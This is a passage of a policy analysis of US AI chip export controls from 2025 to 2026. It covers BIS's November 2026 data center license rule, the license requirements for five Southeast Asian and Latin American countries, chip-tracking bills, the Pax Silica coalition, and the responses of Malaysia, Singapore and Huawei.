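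Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting a separate investigation into possible false declarations related to server purchases, which would be an offense under Singaporean law. The government has stressed that its inquiry into Alice Huang is unrelated to espionage.

The two departments confirmed their investigation. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports divisions inside the administration over the alleged transfers to China.

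American officials investigated and inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it, but the claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China is an allegation. The departments themselves spoke of criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Federal prosecutors have since charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company that they did not name. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reports that the indictment accuses Shao, who worked with Megaspeed, of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The charges against Shao are also allegations, and they do not establish what Megaspeed knew.

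As a penalty, stopping deliveries is far quicker than prosecution, though it only hurts a buyer that still wants more chips. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed about a month after the government asked for its records. The criminal inquiry was still going on some two years after officials first became suspicious, by which time any chips that had reached China in 2024 would have done much of their useful work.

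### Eighteen months with an unenforced rule

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In January 2025, BIS had used the rule to move an older requirement as well as to add new ones. Leaving the rule in place might have been harmless if it had contained only new requirements.

The November 2023 license requirement applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever they took delivery. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that BIS originally put this requirement in § 744.23 of the regulations, which is about users. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved it to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not easily tell whether it had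 also stopped enforcing the older one.

BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year after it had created the doubt. The guidance stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, and that non-enforcement covered only the newer destination controls, in transactions that did not involve a company from Country Group D:5 or Macau, even indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* warned that the confusion may have led companies to violate the rules inadvertently, and noted that BIS had pointed readers to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

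Until further notice, BIS also let data center operators acting in good faith keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had. This was practical, since BIS could hardly have shut down many of Johor's data centers at once, but it also meant that a subsidiary that had received chips without a license might keep using them while its good faith was in dispute.

According to the Sputnik summary, Commerce announced in June that it had closed a potential loophole for shipments through third countries, apparently referring to this guidance. If there had been a loophole, an exporter that used it in 2025 would have broken no rule. But BIS maintains that there never was one, and that such an exporter needed a license it didn't have.

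The replacement that BIS had promised in May 2025 took even longer. In August 2026, AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026) relayed a Korean report that Commerce was planning new rules for the autumn to restrict remote access through cloud services. These were much narrower than a worldwide system for distributing chips. BIS's summary of the rule that followed does not list investment in the United States, a term of the UAE campus deal, among the requirements.

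### The data center license

BIS released the new rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, and comments are due by January 19, 2027.

Its main innovation is a license requirement based on who uses a data center. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. It regulated the chips instead, by their end use. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In H100s, the threshold is:

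12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

About 333 B200s or 200 GB300s are equivalent to 758 H100s, which draw about one megawatt with servers and cooling included. The May 2025 guidance had suggested looking more closely at data centers of ten megawatts or more.

Sites count together if the operator has linked them, meaning they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 400 H100s in Johor to a Chinese developer, and another 400 in Singapore to the same developer. Each site alone is well below the threshold, but if the two are linked, they count as 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license for the next delivery of chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

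The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center in Norway bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. A reseller also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with a small enough share of American content are normally exempt from US export rules, but BIS removed that exemption here.

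BIS gave data centers that already served such customers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat suits this business because an operator in Kuala Lumpur may doubt that an American court will ever fine it but will still want the next generation of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese tenants. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, could benefit greatly. But chips that run a recommender system can be switched to training a language model, and a landlord who sees only electricity use and network traffic may struggle to tell which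 is happening.

The threshold is very low if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that defined a controlled model under the Diffusion Rule. Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold covers almost any AI data center. BIS can defend it because the agency also wants to control the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting work among data centers. A developer that wanted 50,000 H100s without a license would have to rent from 66 data centers and could not link them into one cluster.

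### Five countries and an American exception

Under the second part of the rule, exporters have needed a license since November 19 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. BIS also restored its 2023 license requirements for the three country groups that include China, the Gulf states and parts of Central Asia. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

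Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new license for the five countries. Instead, the exporter has to report the transactions, monthly according to Stan. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data center in Johor without the new license, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French company there has to apply for one and wait.

The exception does not waive the data center license requirement. Like any other company, Microsoft would need a license to rent more than 758 H100s in Johor to a Chinese developer. It would also need one in Norway, which is not among the five listed countries.

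BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A third part of the new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is in a country where AI chips need a license. This affects contract manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung, and designers in Singapore or Malaysia that may have done nothing wrong.

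BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under the export regulations. It did not define "tolerate." Import restrictions would be a heavy penalty for a country whose exports to the United States are worth far more than the chips it buys. BIS may also put companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily cut off exports to them.

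### What BIS removed and what it kept

The same document formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, several of the license exceptions that had eased it, and classification 4E091, which had covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for chips in production, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, for chips made abroad.

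The two systems compare as follows:

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a license | Everywhere, with exceptions by tier | The 2023 country groups and five more countries |
| National limit | 790 million TPP for each Tier 2 country | None |
| Companies with the easiest terms | Those from the United States and 18 partners | Those from the United States |
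| Published security duties for large buyers | 19 paragraphs for trusted companies | Customer checks and reporting |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly for training the most advanced models | License needed above 12 million TPP |
| Closed model weights | License needed from 10²⁶ training operations | Control removed |

Most countries are better off under the new rule. Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland were all in Tier 2, and none of them is among the five. Chinese companies that rent abroad are worse off, because the new license covers ordinary computing as well as frontier training.

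The effect on the five named countries depends on who is buying. They no longer have a national limit, and an American cloud company no longer has to keep its share of chips in Malaysia below 7 percent. But a Malaysian university that wants 100 H100s now needs a supplier with a license, whereas under the old exception for small orders it could have bought them by signing a certificate.

The rules differ more in what a company can do to improve its position. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian operator could have applied for trusted status, added guards and alarms, and received up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Under the new rule, the surest way to avoid the destination license is to have an American parent. Good security may help a license application, but BIS has not promised a set number of chips in return.

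Without the weights control, BIS no longer has a rule against an American company storing a finished model on a poorly guarded server, though it now has one against a Chinese company renting chips in the same building to train a model.

### Costs in Southeast Asia

Garcia Herrero expects Chinese AI companies and the people who financed Southeast Asia's data centers to lose out. In the United States, large cloud companies pay for much of their own construction out of cash flow, bonds and private credit, and data centers they built for themselves made up 48 percent of live capacity in June 2026. The Southeast Asian boom has depended more on Chinese demand. A developer that borrowed to build a data hall for one Chinese tenant still has to repay the loan if the tenant leaves.

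Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centers, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). He thought Malaysia would suffer most, but that Thailand and Indonesia would also be affected.

Supporters of the rule would say much of this is intended. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. If Chinese companies were renting American chips on a large scale, ending the practice was bound to reduce the income of the data centers that rented to them. But some data centers will find American tenants, who can bring in chips without the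 new license.

That answers Beijing's complaint better than Kuala Lumpur's. Renting to Chinese companies was legal when the Malaysian developers signed their contracts, and BIS had said so in opinions in 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the BIS opinions would have a good argument that it did nothing wrong. However, making that argument could cost the operator more than losing the customer.

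Chinese developers that lose their rented Nvidia chips will have more reason to buy from Huawei, which may hurt the United States as well. How much more they can buy depends on how many chips Chinese factories make.

### Why these five?

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, criticizes BIS for not giving evidence for each country on the list. It points out that being a hub for logistics or data centers doesn't show that a country tolerates smuggling, and that BIS did not establish how much of the problem new licenses would solve compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

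We can reasonably guess why four of the five countries were chosen. Megaspeed has its office in Singapore and its building site in Malaysia, and the Chinese rental business grew in Southeast Asia. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) also presents the controls as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms were using. Brazil is harder to explain from the public record. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but it could have published its criteria so that governments would know what to fix. Governments had a similar problem with Tier 1 under the Diffusion Rule.

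Listing five countries also encourages smugglers to use a sixth. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in 2025 that this would happen under any approach that closed one route at a time. BIS can partly address the problem because the Secretary can add a country quickly, without a new negotiation among four departments. The data center license also applies everywhere, so a Chinese company would gain nothing by moving its rented computing from Johor to Mumbai. Smugglers could still move chips through Mumbai until someone detected them.

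### Can BIS enforce it?

A data center operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, including customers that buy through an intermediary. BIS asked for "robust due diligence" from data centers, factories and chip exporters. An honest operator can check a company register and ask questions, but it will have trouble identifying the ultimate owner of, for example, a Dubai startup whose shareholders are two holding companies and a family member. The license requirement depends on what the exporter knew. The Diffusion Rule had similarly relied on customers' statements, but trusted companies would also have had outside assessors and regular inventories.

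BIS will probably find it easier to measure use than ownership. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they know how many chips each account uses. The five-country license also gives BIS a record of who bought what before the chips leave, and the monthly reports provide similar records for American companies. If $2.5 billion of servers were going to an unknown Malaysian firm, an official would at least see the application. The official may not have time to read it properly, though, because BIS has added a worldwide data center license and five busy markets to its workload, along with a 90-day deadline for existing operators.

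The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also be applying a rule that it didn't write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. BIS's staff will have to decide when two data centers are linked and when a system is only a recommender, even though people outside the bureau chose those terms. The White House can settle disputes between departments, and outside authorship doesn't make the rule wrong.

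### Location checks in Congress

Members of Congress have been trying to curb smuggling by making the chips easier to find. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill's central provision, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad, so that officials could reliably verify whether someone had diverted them.

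Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including an on-site audit, a statement from the company that has the chips, and a location check by ping. BIS had suggested the ping method to applicants for national trusted status.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, have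 urged Congress to pass the bill, arguing that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They would also gain from a law that requires such technology.

Rehman, who writes as an amateur, thinks the bill is too weak. It refers to "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows when the inspector is coming can put borrowed servers in the racks. Random visits would be much better. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long for such a fast-changing technology. Letting Commerce choose the mechanism is another weakness, because it could accept a signed statement from the owner, which is worth little if the owner is the smuggler.

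By November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House had approved its version of the defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, the Senate's version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Rehman expected a final text in December.

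A location check would not catch remote access. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Johor, the check would show the chip in Johor, where the exporter said it would be. Congress could separately bring such rentals under the export laws, which would give BIS a firmer legal basis than a rule about the end use of chips. Until then, control over remote access depends mainly on how well cloud providers know their customers and how much they want to keep buying American hardware.

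## How buying countries have acted since May 2025

The American rules applied to exporters and data center operators, but much depended on how governments in the buying countries responded. They could tighten their own controls, join an American-led coalition, seek chips from China or fund their own computing. Analysts writing in early 2025 thought the Diffusion Rule might push middle countries to comply with its terms, turn to China, or build a third set of technologies that relied on neither country.

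Withdrawing the rule removed most of the pressure to choose. From May 2025 an Indian or Polish company could again import AI chips without a license, so its government had little to gain by promising better security. Malaysia and Singapore had more reason to act, because American officials suspected that chips were reaching China through companies there.

### Joining Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department started in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Ten countries signed in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax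 Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU on June 25.

The Netherlands was one of the June signatories. Its company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories need. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the Dutch had earlier chosen not to join despite repeated American overtures.

At least 15 of the countries that joined Pax Silica had been in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Atlantic Council sees a connection between their earlier status and their decision to join. Under earlier initiatives, a country could be a preferred partner for one part of the supply chain but not for another, and India, Singapore and the UAE had objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier. Pax Silica covers all parts of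 the supply chain in one agreement and has no tiers.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* also requires very little of its members. They "encourage", "seek" and "support" cooperation such as building trusted data centers and countering unfair dumping. On export controls, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology. They don't have to adopt American rules or admit inspectors. In return, members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, but the declaration specifies no number of chips and no date. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy.

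The State Department offers members a "concierge" service for buying American AI products, and members can take part in joint investments. The Atlantic Council complained that foreign companies seemed unable to join the full-stack export program's consortia, which made the offer less attractive. The April 2026 rules partly addressed that complaint by letting foreign companies supply data systems, security and applications.

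### A faster lane through customs

On August 12, 2026, the State Department announced the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project, a trade program for the coalition, and said it hoped to commit up to $50 million. The money would pay for a platform that verifies the origin of chips, minerals and other AI goods and speeds them through customs in partner countries, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A pilot would start with Panama's ports and customs agencies.

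The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use cryptography to verify shipments, and use AI to estimate which ones are risky. Qualifying cargo would move faster, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest. Customs officers would still make the legal decisions.

Companies had until August 20, eight days after the announcement, to apply for the money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm an award as of mid-November, though the department may have made one that the site didn't find. The public listing still gave the program's estimated total funding as $0. In March, the department had also announced that it intended to put $250 million into a larger Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much money Congress had provided or the department had spent.

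Even if the platform worked, it would do little to improve access to chips, because it speeds up a shipment only after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has allowed it. Its record of where a crate went might help against diversion on the way to the buyer, but not after delivery.

### Does membership bring chips?

Singapore is the best test of whether membership protects a country from chip controls, and the result is discouraging. On November 15, 2026, Singapore, a founding member, was one of ten members to sign the San Francisco Declaration, a firmer text on protecting the supply chain. The same day, BIS released its new rule and put Singapore on the list of five countries whose chip imports now need a license. The other four, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, were not members, so non-members may have faced a higher risk.

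Kazakhstan and Qatar are also members of the coalition, yet exports of advanced chips to them still need a license. Exports to Switzerland and Kenya, which have not signed, do not need one. The UAE got easier access in July 2026, but BIS attributed this to Emirati help against Iran and investment in the United States. Qatar reached its agreement on 300,000 chips eight days after it signed the San Francisco Declaration. It had been waiting for a deal since May 2025, before the coalition existed, so signing can hardly have been the main cause, though it may have helped keep officials interested.

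The San Francisco text goes further than the original. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, a call for stronger enforcement of national policies, and plans for five working groups. Five of the nine countries that signed with the United States had been in Tier 2: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. As signed, the declaration has no published inspection procedure or penalty, but it could become a real obligation if the working groups produce common export controls.

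### Being in both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then China's rival AI framework. It is the only country known to have joined both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, cites an August Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter in response, telling 35 countries that they had to choose. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," its officials wrote. Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter, or whether it would change the text first.

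The 35 countries were the ones that signed a separate American statement on AI in June. According to MLex's summary, they agreed to favor growth over strict AI regulation. This was the coalition's clearest commitment on how governments should treat AI itself, and it would make safety requirements harder to add later.

The draft letter was an attempt to attach a condition after countries had joined. The condition would have been easier to enforce if members had been receiving something they could lose. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because it holds large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and Washington would lose a supplier by expelling it.

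Washington's own trade with China also made the demand awkward. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, another think tank, said the United States was asking partners to coordinate their export controls while it sold H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee.

Most of the original members of Pax Silica would probably have signed without any chip controls. Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom are close allies that had been in Tier 1 anyway, and they gave up little by signing. India missed the launch in December 2025 and signed two months later at its own AI summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some observers saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. India had spent early 2025 in Tier 2, so it had good reason to want to be inside such a club before anyone wrote the next set of tiers. If that was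 why it signed, India was responding to the prospect of future conditions, since it faced hardly any at the time.

### Malaysia's permits and its planned law

Malaysia is the clearest case of a government changing its rules under American pressure. In early July 2025 the press reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips would require a permit, effective immediately. The ministry relied on the existing Strategic Trade Act, which lets it control goods that are not on its list of strategic items if someone might misuse them. Traders who suspect misuse must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment.

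Malaysia introduced its chip permit to reassure Washington. The permit applies only to American chips, and only when they leave the country or pass through it. Malaysia might have wanted some oversight of its data centers anyway, given how much land and electricity they use, but the permit does nothing about either.

The permit did not cover chips that stayed in Malaysia while a company in Beijing rented them. This fitted American policy fairly well at the time, because renting was mostly legal and American officials were complaining about smuggling. In November 2026, American officials turned their attention to renting, and so did Malaysia. On November 12 the trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data center operations, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).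 BIS released its rule three days later.

The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then told data center operators to comply with the American restrictions, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his government was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips and had asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data center services for third parties. The answer mattered to Malaysian operators because existing data centers with large Chinese customers had only until February 17 to get a license.

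Malaysia had a lot of money at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports data center and cloud investments of 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone, or about $31 billion at four ringgit to the dollar. Data centers lose much of their value if their owners cannot buy new chips. But some projects depend on demand from Chinese companies, so a law that exposed those customers could also hurt the industry it was meant to protect.

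It is unclear how much smuggling Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement prevented, because smugglers can evade it by declaring the servers as something else or not declaring them. The requirement also didn't keep Malaysia off the American list, so another government considering a similar one might reasonably conclude that it would get nothing in return.

### Singapore's investigations and its offer of inspections

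Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025, before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. In June 2025, it helped American officials carry out an on-site check of goods, documents and end use at Megaspeed. It eventually gave Alice Huang, the company's former head, a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and barred her from returning, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

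Singapore's official position is that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but acts against companies that break its own laws or use the country to get around those controls. This makes it harder to say what caused the investigations, because a false declaration can be an offense in Singapore regardless of American policy. But buyers would have had much less reason to lie about where their servers were going if the United States had not restricted the destinations. American controls therefore created the problem Singapore was policing, even though Singapore was not carrying out an American condition.

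According to Garekar, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server company with an office in Singapore. A host government can inspect buildings on its territory but may need American help to get the seller's records.

The November 2026 rule drew a quicker response. On November 17 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. The same day its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Two Singaporean ministries said they were also talking to affected companies about the likely impact, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

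BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before listing any government that had given security assurances in exchange for a larger chip limit. Singapore's offer is some evidence that at least one government would have been willing to talk, but Singapore made it only after becoming subject to the license requirement. Nobody has published what Singapore would get in return.

The requirement also matters less for Singapore than its sales figures suggest. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to Singaporean figures from 2025 that Tham cites. Most of the rest go straight from the factory to other countries. Wong expected some effect on that trade but thought Singapore could manage it. He was more worried about the chips that Singapore's own companies use, because those companies, unlike their American competitors, now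 need licensed suppliers.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

Huawei was the main alternative for buyers who disliked American terms. But Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. He had an interest in showing that export controls were working. SemiAnalysis had projected much higher output, though its figure covered production through the end of 2025.

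Analysts estimate that Huawei's main chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800, or four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, with 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP would be about 8,000, half that of an H100 and lower than the 910C's, although Huawei planned much faster connections between the chips. Huawei has compensated for weaker chips by linking thousands of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

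Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The table compares that plan and Kessler's estimate with what Washington agreed to supply to three Gulf states. It assumes that all of Huawei's 2025 chips were 910Cs and that Qatar buys only GB300s.

| Supply | Chips | Total TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025, Kessler's upper estimate | 200,000 | 2.6 billion | 162,000 |
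| Huawei's planned 910C output in 2026 | 600,000 | 7.7 billion | 485,000 |
| Licenses for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 70,000 | 4.2 billion | 265,000 |
| Qatar's authorization through 2028 | 300,000 | 18 billion | 1.1 million |

Kessler estimates that Huawei's entire 2025 output would not have matched the licenses for two companies in the Gulf. Qatar's authorization would be worth more than twice Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026.

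The offers abroad that became public in 2025 were far smaller. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about buying older Ascend 910Bs, probably in the low thousands, but had not completed any deals. Two months earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Huawei AI processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one.

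That reversal came about a week after BIS warned companies that using Ascend chips could violate American law. The warning may well have influenced it, but a shortage of chips would also explain why Huawei sold so few abroad. Chinese companies wanted more chips than Huawei could make, and Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 in 2026 to increase demand for domestic ones, so Huawei would have had little reason to send large numbers to Malaysia even without the warning.

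### Spending on national computing

Several governments have also spent heavily on domestic computing. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India approved a national AI program worth 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) in March 2024. By late 2025 the program had made some 38,000 AI chips available to Indian researchers and startups at subsidized prices. The Gulf states have committed the most, through the campuses and chip purchases they negotiated with Washington.

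The dates make it hard to credit American controls with these programs. India's came ten months before the Diffusion Rule. The European announcement followed the rule by four weeks, but the EU had already agreed in 2024 to build smaller "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, and was worried about falling behind in AI generally. The rule may have made it easier to argue in Brussels for more spending.

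The programs also rely mostly on American chips. If an Indian startup rents an Nvidia chip from its government instead of an American cloud company, that company can no longer cut off the startup's access, but the US government can still block the next shipment of chips to India. If the Diffusion Rule had been in force, India's 38,000 chips could have used up to three-quarters of the country's three-year limit, assuming each was as powerful as an H100. National programs like these increase demand for American chips, which gives the US government more bargaining power.

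Designing chips would reduce that power, but governments have spent far less on it. In March 2025, a European project called DARE began developing processors based on the open RISC-V standard, with a budget of €240 million for its first three years. The gigafactory proposal is more than 80 times as large. A European processor made in Taiwan could still fall under American export rules.

### The forecasts of early 2025

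The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had warned that middle countries might respond to the Diffusion Rule by buying all the American chips they could while developing their own. India and the Gulf states fit the buying part reasonably well, but there is little sign so far of countries developing their own chips. The forecast has not had a fair test, because CSIS was writing about the longer term and about limits that would have tightened every year but never applied.

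Brad Smith of Microsoft predicted that customers who doubted American supplies would turn to China. Huawei could not have supplied many of them in 2025. The prediction may get a better test in the five countries on the November 2026 list if Huawei's production grows, because companies there again have reason to wonder whether they can get their next delivery.

The Diffusion Rule offered governments more chips in exchange for better security. Malaysia and Singapore instead tightened oversight when they faced investigations or new restrictions, without a published promise of what they would receive. Threats produced action faster than the rule's offers had, although governments had little time to take up the offers because BIS withdrew them after four months. Malaysia also had much more to lose in 2026 than most countries did. A government with a few university clusters and no data center boom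 might have ignored the same threat.
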